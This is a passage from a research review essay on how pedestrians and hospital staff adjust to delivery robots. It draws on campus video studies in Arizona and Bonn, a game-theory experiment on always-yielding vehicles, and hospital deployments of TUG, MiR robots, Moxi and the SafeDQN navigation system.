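Altogether, 105 pedestrians (62%) swerved and 56 (33%) did nothing. Even in the interactions that the researchers classed as normal, 50 of 77 pedestrians swerved, and a count of conflicts would leave out those 50.

The researchers did not publish the same breakdown for robots, but subtracting people's manoeuvres from the overall totals gives an estimate. The robots stopped or slowed in about half of the interactions and swerved in fewer than one in ten. When the person arrived first, the robot stopped or slowed about 70% of the time. In discussing the results, the researchers write that robots in the closer conflicts were more likely to swerve than to carry on, but the totals allow for very few robot swerves.

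The robots braked and the people walked around them, as also happened in many of the English street videos. Counting only sideways movement would therefore miss most of what the robots did to adjust. The adjustment was less one-sided than in Seoul.

It is harder to tell who gave up a turn. In their gymnasium experiment, Vassallo and colleagues calculated who would have crossed first if nobody had reacted. In Arizona, "first" means whoever actually got there first, so a pedestrian who was ahead but let the robot through counts as second.

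The closest passes mostly happened when the robot went first. In a statistical model, the odds of an interaction falling into a more serious category were almost six times higher when it did. One harmless explanation is that people walk close behind a robot once they see it has cleared the way, while a robot that has stopped for a person waits longer before setting off. In dangerous conflicts where the robot went first, half of the pedestrians took no evasive action. Some may have judged the gap correctly, and others may not have noticed the robot.

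Meeting head-on roughly halved the odds that an interaction fell into a more serious category, probably because each party could see the other from further away. The layout of the paths seems to have mattered more than the number of people on them. At one site, where the path was 5.9 metres wide and had no junctions, the cameras recorded no interactions, despite an average of 209 pedestrians and two robots every 15 minutes. Another site had a similar number of robots and half as many pedestrians, but its path was 3.4 metres wide with two junctions, and there were 23 interactions with pedestrians. An operator could therefore improve its record by choosing wide, simple routes, without changing how its robots behave around people.

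### The campus survey

In April 2022, Gehrke and colleagues surveyed 522 people at the two student unions where the robots started their trips, and 371 (71%) said they had changed their path because of a robot while walking or cycling. This figure counts people who had done so at least once over months or years, so it is consistent with the low rate of interactions per robot pass.

As pedestrians, 61% of respondents were comfortable or very comfortable sharing paths with the robots, and 12% were uncomfortable. Having to move aside seems to go with somewhat less comfort, as 57% of those who had changed their path were comfortable, compared with 73% of those who had not. Respondents were less comfortable as cyclists. Of the 268 who gave a view as cyclists, 28% were comfortable and 32% were uncomfortable.

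Respondents also watched five-second videos, filmed from the point of view of someone who moved out of a robot's way either about three seconds or about one second before they would have collided. People who had previously changed their path for a robot were less comfortable with the one-second video, even after the researchers accounted for their general comfort with robots. They were no less comfortable with the three-second video. Earlier encounters may have made them more sensitive to late avoidance in particular, although people who dislike robots may remember moving aside for them more often.

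The sample was skewed toward people likely to view Starship favourably. About three-quarters of respondents had ordered from the robots, 96% were aged 18 to 24, and all were interviewed in buildings where people go to eat. Their answers are a poor guide to how older pedestrians or wheelchair users would feel on a city pavement.

### Paths with and without a robot

Recording the same place with and without a robot measures the robot's effect more directly. Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025), in *PeRoI*, did this at the University of Bonn. Over two weeks, an overhead camera tracked people on a 20-metre-wide pathway between office buildings and on a 50-by-60-metre campus plaza. Nobody had recruited the walkers or told them what to do.

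The dataset contains 18,669 paths, of which 15,461 were recorded with no robot present, 2,948 with a stationary robot, and only 260 with a moving robot. The stationary robots were the Toyota HSR, which has an arm and a roughly human-like upright shape; the dog-like Unitree Go1; and the MPO700, a plain industrial platform on wheels. The only moving robot was the Go1, which a person steered along a fixed route.

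The researchers labelled each path recorded near a robot as avoidance, attraction or neutral. In the table, the neutral share is what remains after subtracting the other two shares.

| Robot | Avoided it | Approached it | Neutral | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSR, stationary | 27.2% | 4.4% | 68.4% | 3.05 m |
| MPO700, stationary | 34.0% | 1.6% | 64.5% | 3.26 m |
| Go1, stationary | 26.4% | 7.8% | 65.8% | 3.24 m |
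| Go1, moving | 26.1% | 8.0% | 65.9% | 3.41 m |

In Bonn, about two-thirds of people walked past each robot without a noticeable change in behavior, whereas in Arizona two-thirds of pedestrians took some evasive action. The two figures are compatible because they describe different groups. Gehrke's team in Arizona counted only people who passed through the same spot as a robot within five seconds of it, while many walkers in Bonn had a wide plaza to walk in and no need to go near the robot.

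People avoided the industrial platform more often than the robot dog, by about eight percentage points, and were less likely to approach it. With 837 and 1,021 paths, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but it could reflect something other than the robots' appearance, such as different crowds on the days each robot was out.

The comparison between the moving and stationary Go1 is much less certain. With only 260 paths for the moving robot, the true difference in avoidance could be about six percentage points in either direction. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a moving robot repels people more strongly because people stayed an average of 17 centimetres further away from it. That is a small difference in an open space, and the share of people who avoided the robot was no higher when it moved.

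All of these percentages depend on how the team filtered and labelled the paths. The team removed paths where people looped or lingered, which may have excluded those who stopped to inspect a robot, so the figures for attraction are probably too low. It also labelled paths by eye, but a pedestrian who curves round a robot might have taken the same curve across an empty plaza. The team could have estimated how often this happens by mixing in some of its 15,461 robot-free paths and labelling them without knowing which were which.

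A bin would have been a useful fourth object. People also walk around bins, so the stationary results do not show how much of the avoidance was a response to a robot rather than to any solid obstacle.

### A stopped robot still takes up space

In Bonn, about a quarter of people avoided a stationary Go1, roughly the same share as avoided a moving one. This is a problem for the training objective that Hirose and colleagues used in *SACSoN*, which gives a stopped robot a perfect score.

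Suppose someone walks half a metre off a straight line to get around a robot, and would do so whether or not it was moving. The person's predicted paths with the robot moving and with it stopped are identical, so the disturbance term in the objective is zero. If the person's path were compared with one on an empty plaza instead, the squared disturbance would be 0.25 square metres for as long as the half-metre detour lasted. PeRoI includes the robot-free paths needed for this comparison.

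The original baseline can reasonably be defended, because stopping may be the least intrusive thing a robot already in a corridor can do at that moment. But the robot can still choose where to stop, and this objective gives it no reason to move to the wall first.

Stopping can even be worse than continuing to move. Brown and colleagues filmed an airport cleaning robot that stopped directly in the path of two approaching groups. Both groups slowed, then split to pass on either side. If the robot had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way.

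### Smaller studies on city streets

The two large datasets come from universities. Evidence from ordinary pavements is thinner, but it points the same way.

For *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022), students at San José State University watched Kiwibot robots for 12 hours, nine downtown and three at a shopping mall. The robots often stopped and started for no obvious reason. People would stop as well, look at the face on the robot's screen, and then go round it or change direction. The students saw robots go round people far less often, both on the wide downtown pavements and in the more crowded mall.

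The robots had close calls with people, dogs, cars and cyclists but no collisions in 12 hours. That is not very reassuring, because the result is still consistent with a true rate of one collision every four hours. The students also counted nine occasions when a robot got stuck and three when one tipped over. Bystanders helped every time, which is also a form of accommodation and took more effort than stepping aside. Once, construction workers freed a robot from wires on an active site.

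In a survey of 82 people on the street and at the mall, more than 90% reacted positively to delivery robots and more than 80% said they felt safe or very safe around them. Many had never seen one in person, so their answers partly reflect how they imagined the robots. Kiwibot and the city supported the project, and the city wrote the questions.

Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, observed 25 encounters with Serve's robots in West Hollywood. Eleven pedestrians veered, five stopped or slowed, and nine did not react. So 64% adjusted, but with so few encounters the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. A later passage contradicts this count by giving 64% as the share who reacted neutrally. Marohn also reports larger detours on narrow pavements and in denser crowds. This is plausible, but only six people in the whole study veered by a metre or more, so there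 is very little data to compare pavement widths.

In *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses*, Tong, Simoni and colleagues (2025) drove a small robot around the campus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm on 101 trips between September 2024 and March 2025. Its sensors measured the speed, density and path of pedestrians within ten metres, giving 900 records from nine stretches of pavement and crossing.

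People walked more slowly where it was crowded, narrow or uneven, and the robot's speed closely followed theirs. Tong and colleagues therefore suggest that a delivery robot's speed could be an inexpensive measure of how easy a pavement is to walk on. But a person was driving the robot and could match the crowd's pace. The robot was also present for every measurement, so we cannot tell from the data whether the people around it would have walked faster or straighter without it.

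When pavements filled up in the study, pedestrians often stepped onto the grass or into the traffic lane instead of slowing down. On a street with no grass, a delivery robot that takes up the last free metre of pavement could lead people to step into the road.

### Whether people get used to robots

The Arizona figures suggest that swerving does not fade completely as people get used to robots. Starship's robots had been on campus for two and a half years when the cameras went up, and most pedestrians in close encounters still swerved. Some of those students had only just arrived, however. Nearly half of the students in the later survey were in their first year.

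The robots in Seoul were also well past their first year, and people still gave way to them. In both districts, Cheon and Shin saw people keep their distance from each other but freely touch the robots or fiddle with their antennas. In the quieter district, some people opened the lids of parked robots. A passing distance learned from how people treat strangers may not match the distance they want, or give, when they meet a robot.

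Cheon and Shin also met workers who had come to know the robots well and so made room for them earlier and more skilfully. A building manager could tell a test day from an ordinary one by whether a young employee was following the robot. A security guard, who said "Corners are the problem," had worked out that the robots could not see sideways.

*RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) reports that engagement with public robots often dips or changes as the novelty wears off, but that most studies pool different users and few follow individuals through repeated encounters. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind participants used a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks. That is unusually long for this field, but these participants had chosen to use a robot.

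Comfort may not change much within a single session. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 volunteers met a robot head-on in a hallway 3.2 metres wide, at 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second. Their average comfort ratings stayed flat over five consecutive passes at the same speed. Twenty of the 32 were already familiar with mobile robots, so much of their adjustment may have happened earlier. Five passes in a hallway also cannot show how comfort changes over a year of meeting a robot on the way to work.

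No published study seems to have measured the paths of the same bystanders around a robot over months. A fixed camera that records for a week when a service starts and again a year later would be enough, although matching individuals would raise privacy problems.

### Robots that always yield

People might also learn to take advantage of a robot. If a robot stops for anything in its way, a pedestrian can step in front of it without risking a collision, and in a busy place the robot may never get through. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, argue that a vehicle can avoid this problem by not always giving way.

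Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 second by waiting, a collision is as bad as losing U seconds, and the vehicle fails to yield with probability p. On average, stepping out is as bad as losing p × U seconds, so waiting is better only if p is greater than 1/U. If U is 100, waiting is better only if the vehicle holds its course more than 1% of the time. If the vehicle always yields, stepping out is always better.

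Soni and Fox use a longer version of this game, in which both sides repeatedly choose to go fast or slow as they approach each other. Each becomes more likely to yield as the distance shrinks, but is never certain to. They programmed a small passenger vehicle to play this way and asked 27 volunteers to cross its path 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to slow down by stepping on every floor tile with one foot.

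The model fitted the pedestrians' choices well, but only if they treated a "crash" as being as bad as a delay of about 3 seconds, which is far too low for a real collision. Soni and Fox think people were also trying to keep the vehicle from coming uncomfortably close, which is less bad than being hit. The volunteers also knew that an operator on board would stop the vehicle if they were in danger. The operator had to make three emergency stops, and the volunteers involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard.

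Some people will therefore take advantage of a vehicle if they know it will always stop for them. No participant encountered a vehicle that always yielded, so the experiment does not show how many people would do this on a pavement or whether they would learn to do it from experience.

The field evidence gives little sign that pedestrians routinely exploit robots' willingness to yield. When pedestrians in Arizona reached the crossing point first, 54 of 74 swerved, even though Starship's robots usually stopped or slowed for them. People who expected the robot to brake could have walked straight on. But Gehrke and colleagues had excluded all deliberate encounters from their sample, which would include anyone stepping out to make a robot stop. In San José, the second most common reaction was interfering with the robot, sometimes by accident and sometimes by stepping in front of it out of curiosity.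 Children who obstruct robots in malls seem to do it for fun. A robot may need to respond differently to people who test it for amusement than to people who cut in front of it to save time.

The proposed remedy, in which a robot sometimes comes too close so that people will respect it, also makes people uncomfortable on purpose. This conflicts with the principle that robots should not cause stress. A milder approach would be for the robot to move off promptly and visibly when its turn comes. That might discourage people from cutting in, and it would also have shortened the wait for the window cleaner in England.

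### When robots learn from people who have already adapted

Francis and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that people refine their behaviour around a robot over time, and that designers could use this to train pedestrians instead of adapting the robot. Designers could also train pedestrians this way without intending to. Once people have changed how they behave around robots, recordings of them become part of the data for the next robot.

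If a robot follows a simple rule to drive straight down a pavement, regular pedestrians learn to step aside. The recordings then show the robot carrying on as a person approaches, and the path clearing. A policy trained to imitate the robot's actions learns to carry on when someone approaches. If a remote operator was steering and had noticed that people step aside, the policy would learn the same behaviour from the operator's choices.

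A robot that predicts people's movements can reach the same result in another way. Suppose its planner can sidestep, which delays it by 1 second, or drive straight on, which causes no delay if the person moves and a 3-second delay if the robot has to brake. If half of the people in the training data stepped aside, driving straight on causes an average delay of 1.5 seconds, so the robot sidesteps. If 80% stepped aside, the average delay is 0.6 seconds, so the robot drives straight on and becomes less considerate, even though nobody has changed its objective. More people then learn to move, and the next set of recordings may show 90% stepping aside.

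These figures are hypothetical, but the necessary data and model exist. Alongside the PeRoI dataset, Agrawal and colleagues built a model that predicts how pedestrians will walk, and they trained the part that handles robots on paths where people took evasive action. Its predictions on their own data were off by 0.74 metres on average, compared with 1.12 metres for an older model. Better prediction should make a robot safer, but a robot trained among simulated pedestrians who take evasive action could learn that people get out of the way. Some of the systems described earlier avoid this by training with simulated people who never make room.

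Recordings made from a robot can also distort predictions because the robot may change how people walk. In JRDB, an established dataset of such recordings, people moved at a median speed of only 0.25 metres per second. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to confined spaces and to the nearby robot, which may have made people cautious and caused them to stop often. A model trained on those recordings might learn hesitation around a robot as the normal way to walk.

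The objective in *SACSoN* should resist this drift because it penalises a robot for changing people's paths, but it works only if the change happens during the recording. A delivery driver in Seoul who moves a cart before the lunchtime robots arrive has already made way for them by the time their sensors detect the scene. The sensors record a clear pavement and a person standing still, so the model predicts the same path with and without the robot. As people get better at making way for robots, less of their effort appears in this kind of data.

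It is not always bad for people to adapt to robots. Pedestrians have adapted to trams, which never swerve, and a robot that behaves predictably is easier to plan around. But not everyone can adapt in the same way. If 95% of the people in the data step aside, a predictor can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong about most people who use wheelchairs, cannot see the robot or are carrying a child. A planner that relies on the average would be hardest on the people least able to move.

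There is no public evidence that this loop has happened in a commercial fleet, and outsiders lack the data to check. An operator could check by measuring, before and after each software update, how far robots and pedestrians each move aside. The cameras used would also have to record people before the robot comes into view. If deliveries became faster while pedestrians' share of the total movement aside rose from 60% to 80%, at least some of the time saved would have come from pedestrians giving way more.

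## Workplace studies of hospital robots

Hospital staff may meet the same delivery robot several times in a shift, usually while busy with something else, so their opinion of it depends partly on what it interrupts. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) found in *Robots in organizations* that a robot could fit in well on one ward and meet resistance on another in the same hospital.

Most hospital studies test learned norms only indirectly. The older robots followed fixed routines, and the maker of Moxi has not published how the robot decides who gives way in a corridor. But staff can describe working around a robot for months or years, unlike pedestrians who pass one in the street.

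### One robot on two kinds of ward

Mutlu and Forlizzi did ethnographic research, which usually combines observation with interviews, at a hospital that used TUG, a box-shaped robot made by Aethon. It drove itself along corridors and into lifts, carrying supplies such as drugs and linen, and announced its deliveries aloud.

Mutlu and Forlizzi found that staff on postnatal units made the robot part of their work and social life, while on medical units it disrupted work and staff resisted it. According to *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a summary of the research, one postnatal worker called the robot, TUG, "my buddy". Staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying. Some staff kicked it, and more admitted they had thought about doing so.

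Much of the anger concerned interruptions. TUG could not detect whether anyone was free to listen when it announced itself. One member of the nursing staff recalled swearing at it during a phone call and threatening to kick it in the camera if it spoke again. On a quiet ward, the announcement saves staff from checking whether a delivery has come, but it is much less welcome to a nurse who is writing down a change to a patient's medication.

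Staff also objected to the way TUG moved. One said that they stood aside for patients, but that the robot "just barrels right on". People in a hospital corridor generally let the most urgent traffic through first, so a patient on a trolley goes ahead of a cart of sheets, but TUG did not follow that order. *Robots make rounds*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes a TUG called Luke that says "Please step aside" when it meets an obstacle. A request that is fair to two colleagues chatting in a doorway is rude to a nurse helping a patient take their first steps after an operation.

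Heavy traffic and clutter on the medical units caused the robot to break down in the corridor. A stopped robot is one more obstacle for people already short of space and time.

Some of the difference between the oncology and postnatal units came from scheduling and staffing, and had little to do with how politely the robot behaved. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot (2010) explains that TUG ran at fixed hours and needed a person to load it with linen. Oncology workers often had to interrupt their work to take a patient to the operating room, so there might be nobody to load the robot when it was due. They came to see it as an inefficient worker that could not respond to urgent situations. In the postnatal unit, a maintenance worker who did not have to move patients was always there to load it.

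The two kinds of unit differed in workload, patients, corridors and staffing, so the study does not show how much each difference mattered. If the oncology ward had employed someone to load linen, its staff might have tolerated more of the interruptions. Mutlu and Forlizzi list a poor balance of perceived drawbacks and benefits among the reasons for the resistance.

The finding still poses a problem for preference learning. If postnatal staff prefer an announcement and oncology staff prefer silence, pooling their choices cancels out both preferences, as happens whenever raters split evenly. Francis and colleagues' formula allows for such differences by letting the weight on each principle depend on context, but someone has to tell the robot which ward it is on, what the staff there are doing and whether they mind.

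UW–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010) reported that Aethon was using the findings to improve TUG's design, but did not specify which behaviours the company planned to change.

### Kitchen staff and porters in a Danish basement

Two groups of workers who share a corridor with a robot can also disagree about it. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, studied a medium-sized Danish hospital that had installed mobile robots in 2016. The robots, MiR Hook 100s, towed heavy cutlery carts through the basement so that kitchen staff would not have to. In May 2020 the researchers interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them from the kitchen, watched two robots at work and took a tour led by kitchen staff.

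The basement's narrow hallways already had one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for heavier traffic, such as the porters' trucks. Nobody had formally assigned the robots to either lane. The hospital and the robots' developers then marked separate robot lanes at the junctions to show people where the robots would go, and the hospital expected the robots to stay in these lanes.

The robots left their marked lanes to get round trucks, pedestrians and things on the floor, and often drove down the middle of the hallway. They were slow, and they stopped whenever a person or object came too close. Staff found the stops infuriating because they did not realise that the robots were avoiding a collision. The markings were meant to help people predict the robots' movements, but they misled them. An unmarked junction might have caused less irritation, since people would have had no lane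 to rely on.

Porters had the most reason to complain, because the robots slowed them down, were hard to overtake and did none of their work. Some porters refused to adjust to the robots. It was not uncommon for frustrated workers to switch the robots off, lock them in rooms or pour food into them.

Kitchen staff, who were supposed to benefit from the robots, could not rely on them. They could see on a tablet where a robot was, but not what it was doing or why it had stopped. Eight of the 16 staff were doing tasks that the robots should have done. A robot that met an obstacle it could not get round waited, sometimes until its battery ran down, and staff often left boxes in the hallway without knowing that this was a problem. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup concluded that the kitchen staff had become the robots' caretakers.

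The robots had been in the building for about four years by then, so novelty is unlikely to explain the anger. But the researchers found interviewees by asking each one to suggest others, which can over-represent people who share a view. They also visited in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when basement traffic may have been unusual.

Tornbjerg Eriksen's thesis, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (2023), draws on fieldwork at three Danish hospitals and a review of earlier studies. It found that cooperation suffered when staff expected too much of the robots and when the robots added to their workload. Cooperation went better when everyone knew who was responsible for the robots, the building suited the robots, and the hospital had dedicated support staff. At one hospital, for example, a technical manager took charge of the robots and dealt with faults immediately. The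 laboratory technicians who used the robots depended heavily on that manager, and the robots had simple, well-defined jobs.

Most of these conditions concern the hospital, and a better navigation policy would not create them. But a robot in the basement that kept to one side, or pulled in to let a truck overtake, would have given the porters fewer reasons to sabotage it.

### Loading, unloading and cleaning

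Robots can also move work from one group of staff to another. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a systematic review, describes a study in which TUG cut the average time between a pharmacy receiving an order and sending it out by 29.6%. Technicians spent less time on deliveries, and the estimated saving was $14,100 a year. Nurses rated the robot well for reliability, but they were unhappy about taking over the sorting and storing of medicines from technicians, extra work that the pharmacy's figures would not have included.

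In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) tried to count the work staff do for delivery robots by simulating 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany. The records did not say what was in each delivery or how long each step took, so the researchers assumed both. In their model, a person has to load the robot, sort out any problem with it and meet it at the other end. Someone also has to clean it after it carries a specimen or instruments.

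Loading and handing over an item take the same time whoever carries it, so the extra work consists of the other steps. Coordinating with the robot takes 2.1 minutes on average. Faults occur on 2% of trips and take an average of 12 minutes to fix, which adds 0.24 minutes per trip, and cleaning takes 2 minutes. The total for a specimen is

2.1 + 0.24 + 2 ≈ 4.3 minutes

A staff member walking at the model's speed of 72 metres per minute would cover about 310 metres in that time. On shorter trips, using the robot takes more staff time than it saves, even without counting the time spent walking to meet it. The threshold for medicines is about 170 metres because they do not require the cleaning step. A robot is therefore more useful for deliveries across a large campus than for deliveries to the next ward.

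The timing of these requests matters too. In one version of the model, software assigned each delivery to a robot or a human transporter to minimize late deliveries. No transporter was free at the start of 46% of the robot trips, compared with 18% when a similar share of deliveries was assigned to robots at random. The software tended to send robots when people were busy, and each robot then needed help from those same people. A rule that sent a robot only when someone was idle halved the number of requests for staff help and reduced lateness, mostly by using robots less. Average lateness was lowest when people carried everything.

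An earlier paper by Siwek and Świetlicka, *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), also found no time saving. Its main experiment added two robots to a simulated hospital with a small transport team. Supporting the robots took 56.4 minutes of staff time a day per 100 beds, and the transporters had 11.5 minutes less idle time in breaks of at least ten minutes. The share of deliveries that were late or incomplete rose by 0.37 percentage points. These figures depend heavily on the assumed staffing and handling times, and a hospital whose robots needed less coordination could get different results.

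Siwek and Świetlicka cite a seven-month study on a nuclear medicine ward, where a delivery robot and a messaging app had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were. Staff may accept a slow robot for some jobs. In *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, nurses did not mind if a robot took longer than a person to fetch an item, but they thought speed mattered more for medicines.

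### Moxi in American hospitals

Moxi, the one-armed robot from Diligent Robotics, came with a stronger claim to social skill than TUG. Its founders wanted it to respond to requests in a "socially intelligent" way. In MobiHealthNews' *'A little bit sci-fi'*, Diligent also describes preparing staff with about two weeks of practice deliveries of water, sweets and notes before the robot starts work.

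The published evaluations are mostly small pilots. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), a peer-reviewed paper, summarises two. In the first, which involved three academic and teaching hospitals, the average number of deliveries at one site grew significantly over four weeks. The second found that Moxi delivered medicines four times faster than staff said deliveries had previously taken. This compares the robot's log with staff recollections, and staff may remember the worst delays best, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

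Moxi also reportedly travelled 298 miles during the second pilot. Nurses may have been spared less walking than that, because the robot could have taken longer routes than a nurse would, or carried things that a nurse would have combined with another errand or sent through a pneumatic tube.

Diligent's own figures have the same limitation. The company told Proof News that its robots had completed more than 1.3 million tasks, and in 2024 it announced 100,000 autonomous lift rides. By these counts the robots do a lot of work, but to calculate the nursing time saved, a hospital would have to know how long each errand would have taken a nurse and subtract the time staff spent loading, meeting and rescuing the robot. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*, a 2026 review, warns that evidence on mobile robots in clinical laboratories often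 comes from pilots or vendor-led case studies, and advises laboratories to check the benefits for themselves.

Serve, which now owns Diligent, expects to earn $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital. If an hour of nursing costs a hospital a hypothetical $60, the robots would have to free about 9 to 18 hours of nursing time every day to pay for themselves through that saving alone.

Even a well-supported pilot may leave most staff with little experience of the robots. ChristianaCare's *Charting Nurse Led Innovation* describes a three-year, nurse-led project that began in 2022 to test whether collaborative robots could take over nurses' non-clinical work. The project had three robots for more than 80 inpatient units, or about one for every 27. Nurses who rarely see a robot have less reason to be annoyed by it, but also less chance to save time by using it.

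A 2026 Proof News investigation gives the fullest independent account of Moxi in daily use. MultiCare, which runs 13 hospitals in Washington state, had up to 14 Moxi robots. Good Samaritan, near Seattle, introduced Moxi in the summer of 2023 and stopped using it in July 2024. Tacoma General stopped in August 2025.

Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan, said Moxi got lost in corridors, asked for help with lift buttons and went back and forth between lift doors. It spun in circles if something blocked its charging spot. Lapkin and colleagues would not trust it with blood samples, because a late sample might be unusable and they would have to draw blood again from a critically ill patient. Another nurse there said they used Moxi to send sweets to other floors, which was meant as practice, more than for anything else.

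Most of these failures involved finding the way or using lifts, and a learned norm about people would not have fixed them. One exception occurred at Tacoma General, where Moxi wedged a nurse into a corner of a lift. Passengers normally leave each other a way out, and a robot that weighs 136 kilograms is hard to squeeze past. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* also reports complaints that the robots "got in the way", which might concern how they moved around people, their size or where they broke down.

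Diligent and MultiCare gave a different account. Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, called MultiCare an important early partner that had helped improve how Moxi used lifts. Diligent had kept engineers on site to make changes quickly, which may explain some of the handlers whom nurses saw walking with the robots. Nurses had said that the hospitals already had pneumatic tubes, and Thomaz replied that Moxi carried bulkier loads and could make several stops. Thomaz hoped to work with MultiCare again when the next model was ready. MultiCare's spokesperson said the hospitals had learned a great deal about what worked and what needed adjusting.

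The nurses' grievances went beyond the robot. Moxi arrived at Good Samaritan during contract negotiations, when nurses were asking for more staff to cover their breaks, and one said it felt as though the hospital thought robots were worth the money and nurses were not. The Washington State Nurses Association later published a mock obituary for Moxi and used it to call for safer staffing. A nurse who resents the decision to buy a robot is likely to be less patient when it blocks a corridor. But managers had reached a similar conclusion about the robot's usefulness, telling staff at Tacoma General that use of the robots "was not extensive".

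It is unclear how typical MultiCare was. Stephanie Jesso, an engineer at Binghamton University, looked at Reddit posts about Moxi and found that all 19 users who said they had worked with the robot were negative about it. People with a complaint are more likely to post, and the five hospitals that told Proof News they were still using the robots presumably see some benefit. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of similar wards with and without Moxi that subtracts the time staff spend helping the robot from the time it saves them.

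A broader study suggests why such robots struggle. The researchers who summarised the Moxi pilots also spent 53 hours watching nurses in a New England hospital, including its emergency department and intensive care units. They identified 78 barriers to using robots and other technology, such as unpredictable patients, equipment that people don't put back, and technology that works at a different pace from the staff. They think robots are best suited to background jobs for now.

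### Learning to avoid urgent cases

A robot that could recognise an emergency might avoid the most harmful interruptions. Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) built a navigation system for this purpose, SafeDQN, which they describe in *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*. It plans a delivery robot's route to avoid high-acuity patients, who are severely ill and need immediate care.

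The robot cannot diagnose anyone, so it looks at the staff. Taylor's team had spent several years designing technology with emergency department workers, who said that the sickest patients usually have more people attending to them. The researchers also reasoned that staff treating these patients move faster. SafeDQN combines the two clues in an acuity score:

AS = v × P / (1 + T)

Here v is the average amount of movement in a video of the scene, P is the largest number of people visible in it, and T is the number of patients in the department. With nine patients, six people moving quickly around a bed (v = 0.8) give a score of 0.48, and two people moving slowly (v = 0.2) give 0.04. T is the same for every patient at a given moment, so it changes the scores but not their order.

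For training data, the researchers collected 689 short clips from YouTube. Most came from documentaries and reality shows such as "Boston EMS", according to UC San Diego's *This System Helps Robots Better Navigate Emergency Rooms*. The researchers used people-counting software to sort the clips into 139 high-acuity and 550 low-acuity ones. Clinicians did not label the clips, so nobody checked whether the patients in the high-acuity group were sicker.

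The number of people and how much they move are sensible clues to an emergency, but they can mislead. One nurse standing still to give a dangerous drug would get a low score, while a crowd of students on a teaching round might get a high one. Television editors choose dramatic scenes, and a hand-held camera can make a calm room look full of movement. A robot trained on such clips might not recognise quieter emergencies.

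SafeDQN uses reinforcement learning in a simulated department divided into squares. A neural network estimates the total future reward for moving up, down, left or right from each square, and the robot usually takes the move with the highest estimate. The robot earns 1 point for reaching its destination. It loses 0.30 for entering a square with a high-acuity patient, 0.15 for one with a low-acuity patient, 0.75 for entering a patient's room, 0.25 for returning to a square and 0.04 for an ordinary step.

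These penalties determine how long a detour the robot will take. Replacing a high-acuity square with an ordinary one reduces the total penalty by 0.26 points, and each extra step adds 0.04. If future rewards count in full, a detour of up to six extra steps is worthwhile. For a low-acuity patient, the reduction is 0.11, which justifies only two extra steps. The robot learns a route, but the researchers set the norm when they chose the penalties. They did not use raters or demonstrations to set it, although staff had influenced the design.

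Taylor and colleagues compared SafeDQN with two standard route-finding methods, A* and Dijkstra's algorithm, on four maps. They ran each method 100 times and measured movement in the videos in two ways. The table shows averages across the eight combinations of map and movement measure.

| Method | Steps per trip | High-acuity penalties per 100 trips | Low-acuity penalties per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
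| SafeDQN | 11.4 | 6 | 75 |
| A* | 11.5 | 19 | 39 |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 11.4 | 28 | 24 |

Of the three methods, SafeDQN disturbed the sickest patients least often and the less sick ones most often. The penalties favour that trade-off, and many clinicians might agree with it. Most of SafeDQN's advantage came from one of the eight sets of results. In the other seven, the three methods averaged between 3 and 10 high-acuity penalties per 100 trips.

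In two of the eight sets, at least one other method took a shorter route on average than SafeDQN, so UC San Diego's announcement overstated the results when it said that SafeDQN found the safest and most efficient paths in all cases. The comparison also favored SafeDQN, because the other methods searched only for a short path and had no information about patients. Dijkstra's algorithm can weight squares differently, so the researchers could have given it the same penalties to test whether learning added anything to the acuity score.

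The simulation left out much of what makes an emergency department difficult. Patients did not move, and staff did not react to the robot. The simulated robot saw the video for a square only after moving there, so it could not detect an emergency before reaching it. A real robot would have to judge the scene from further away, with curtains and equipment in the way. The researchers acknowledged that blocked views and patients' privacy would make cameras hard to use.

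Taylor's team planned to test SafeDQN on a physical robot at a medical training centre. No published work indicates that they did, or that any hospital has used it. In *Hospitals of the Future* (2022), Taylor, Murakami and colleagues wrote that there was still a lack of work on robots in emergency departments. Taylor's later *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* (2025) describes robotic carts of emergency supplies that were only "seemingly autonomous".

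*Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes a planner that tries to resolve conflicts with people in hospitals instead of treating people as obstacles. The researchers asked healthcare workers at Sant'Andrea Hospital for feedback on the planner's performance, but had not yet deployed their bedside robot in a real hospital.

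A system that worked in one emergency department might also need changes for the next. Matsumoto and Riek (2024) point out in *Telepresence Robots for Dynamic, Safety-Critical Environments* that departments vary considerably in their patients, space and noise. Taylor and colleagues expected a department with many severely ill patients to need a higher threshold for high acuity, because otherwise the robot might find no way through. With different thresholds, a robot would treat the same crowd around a bed as an emergency in one hospital and as normal in another.

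### Colleagues and strangers

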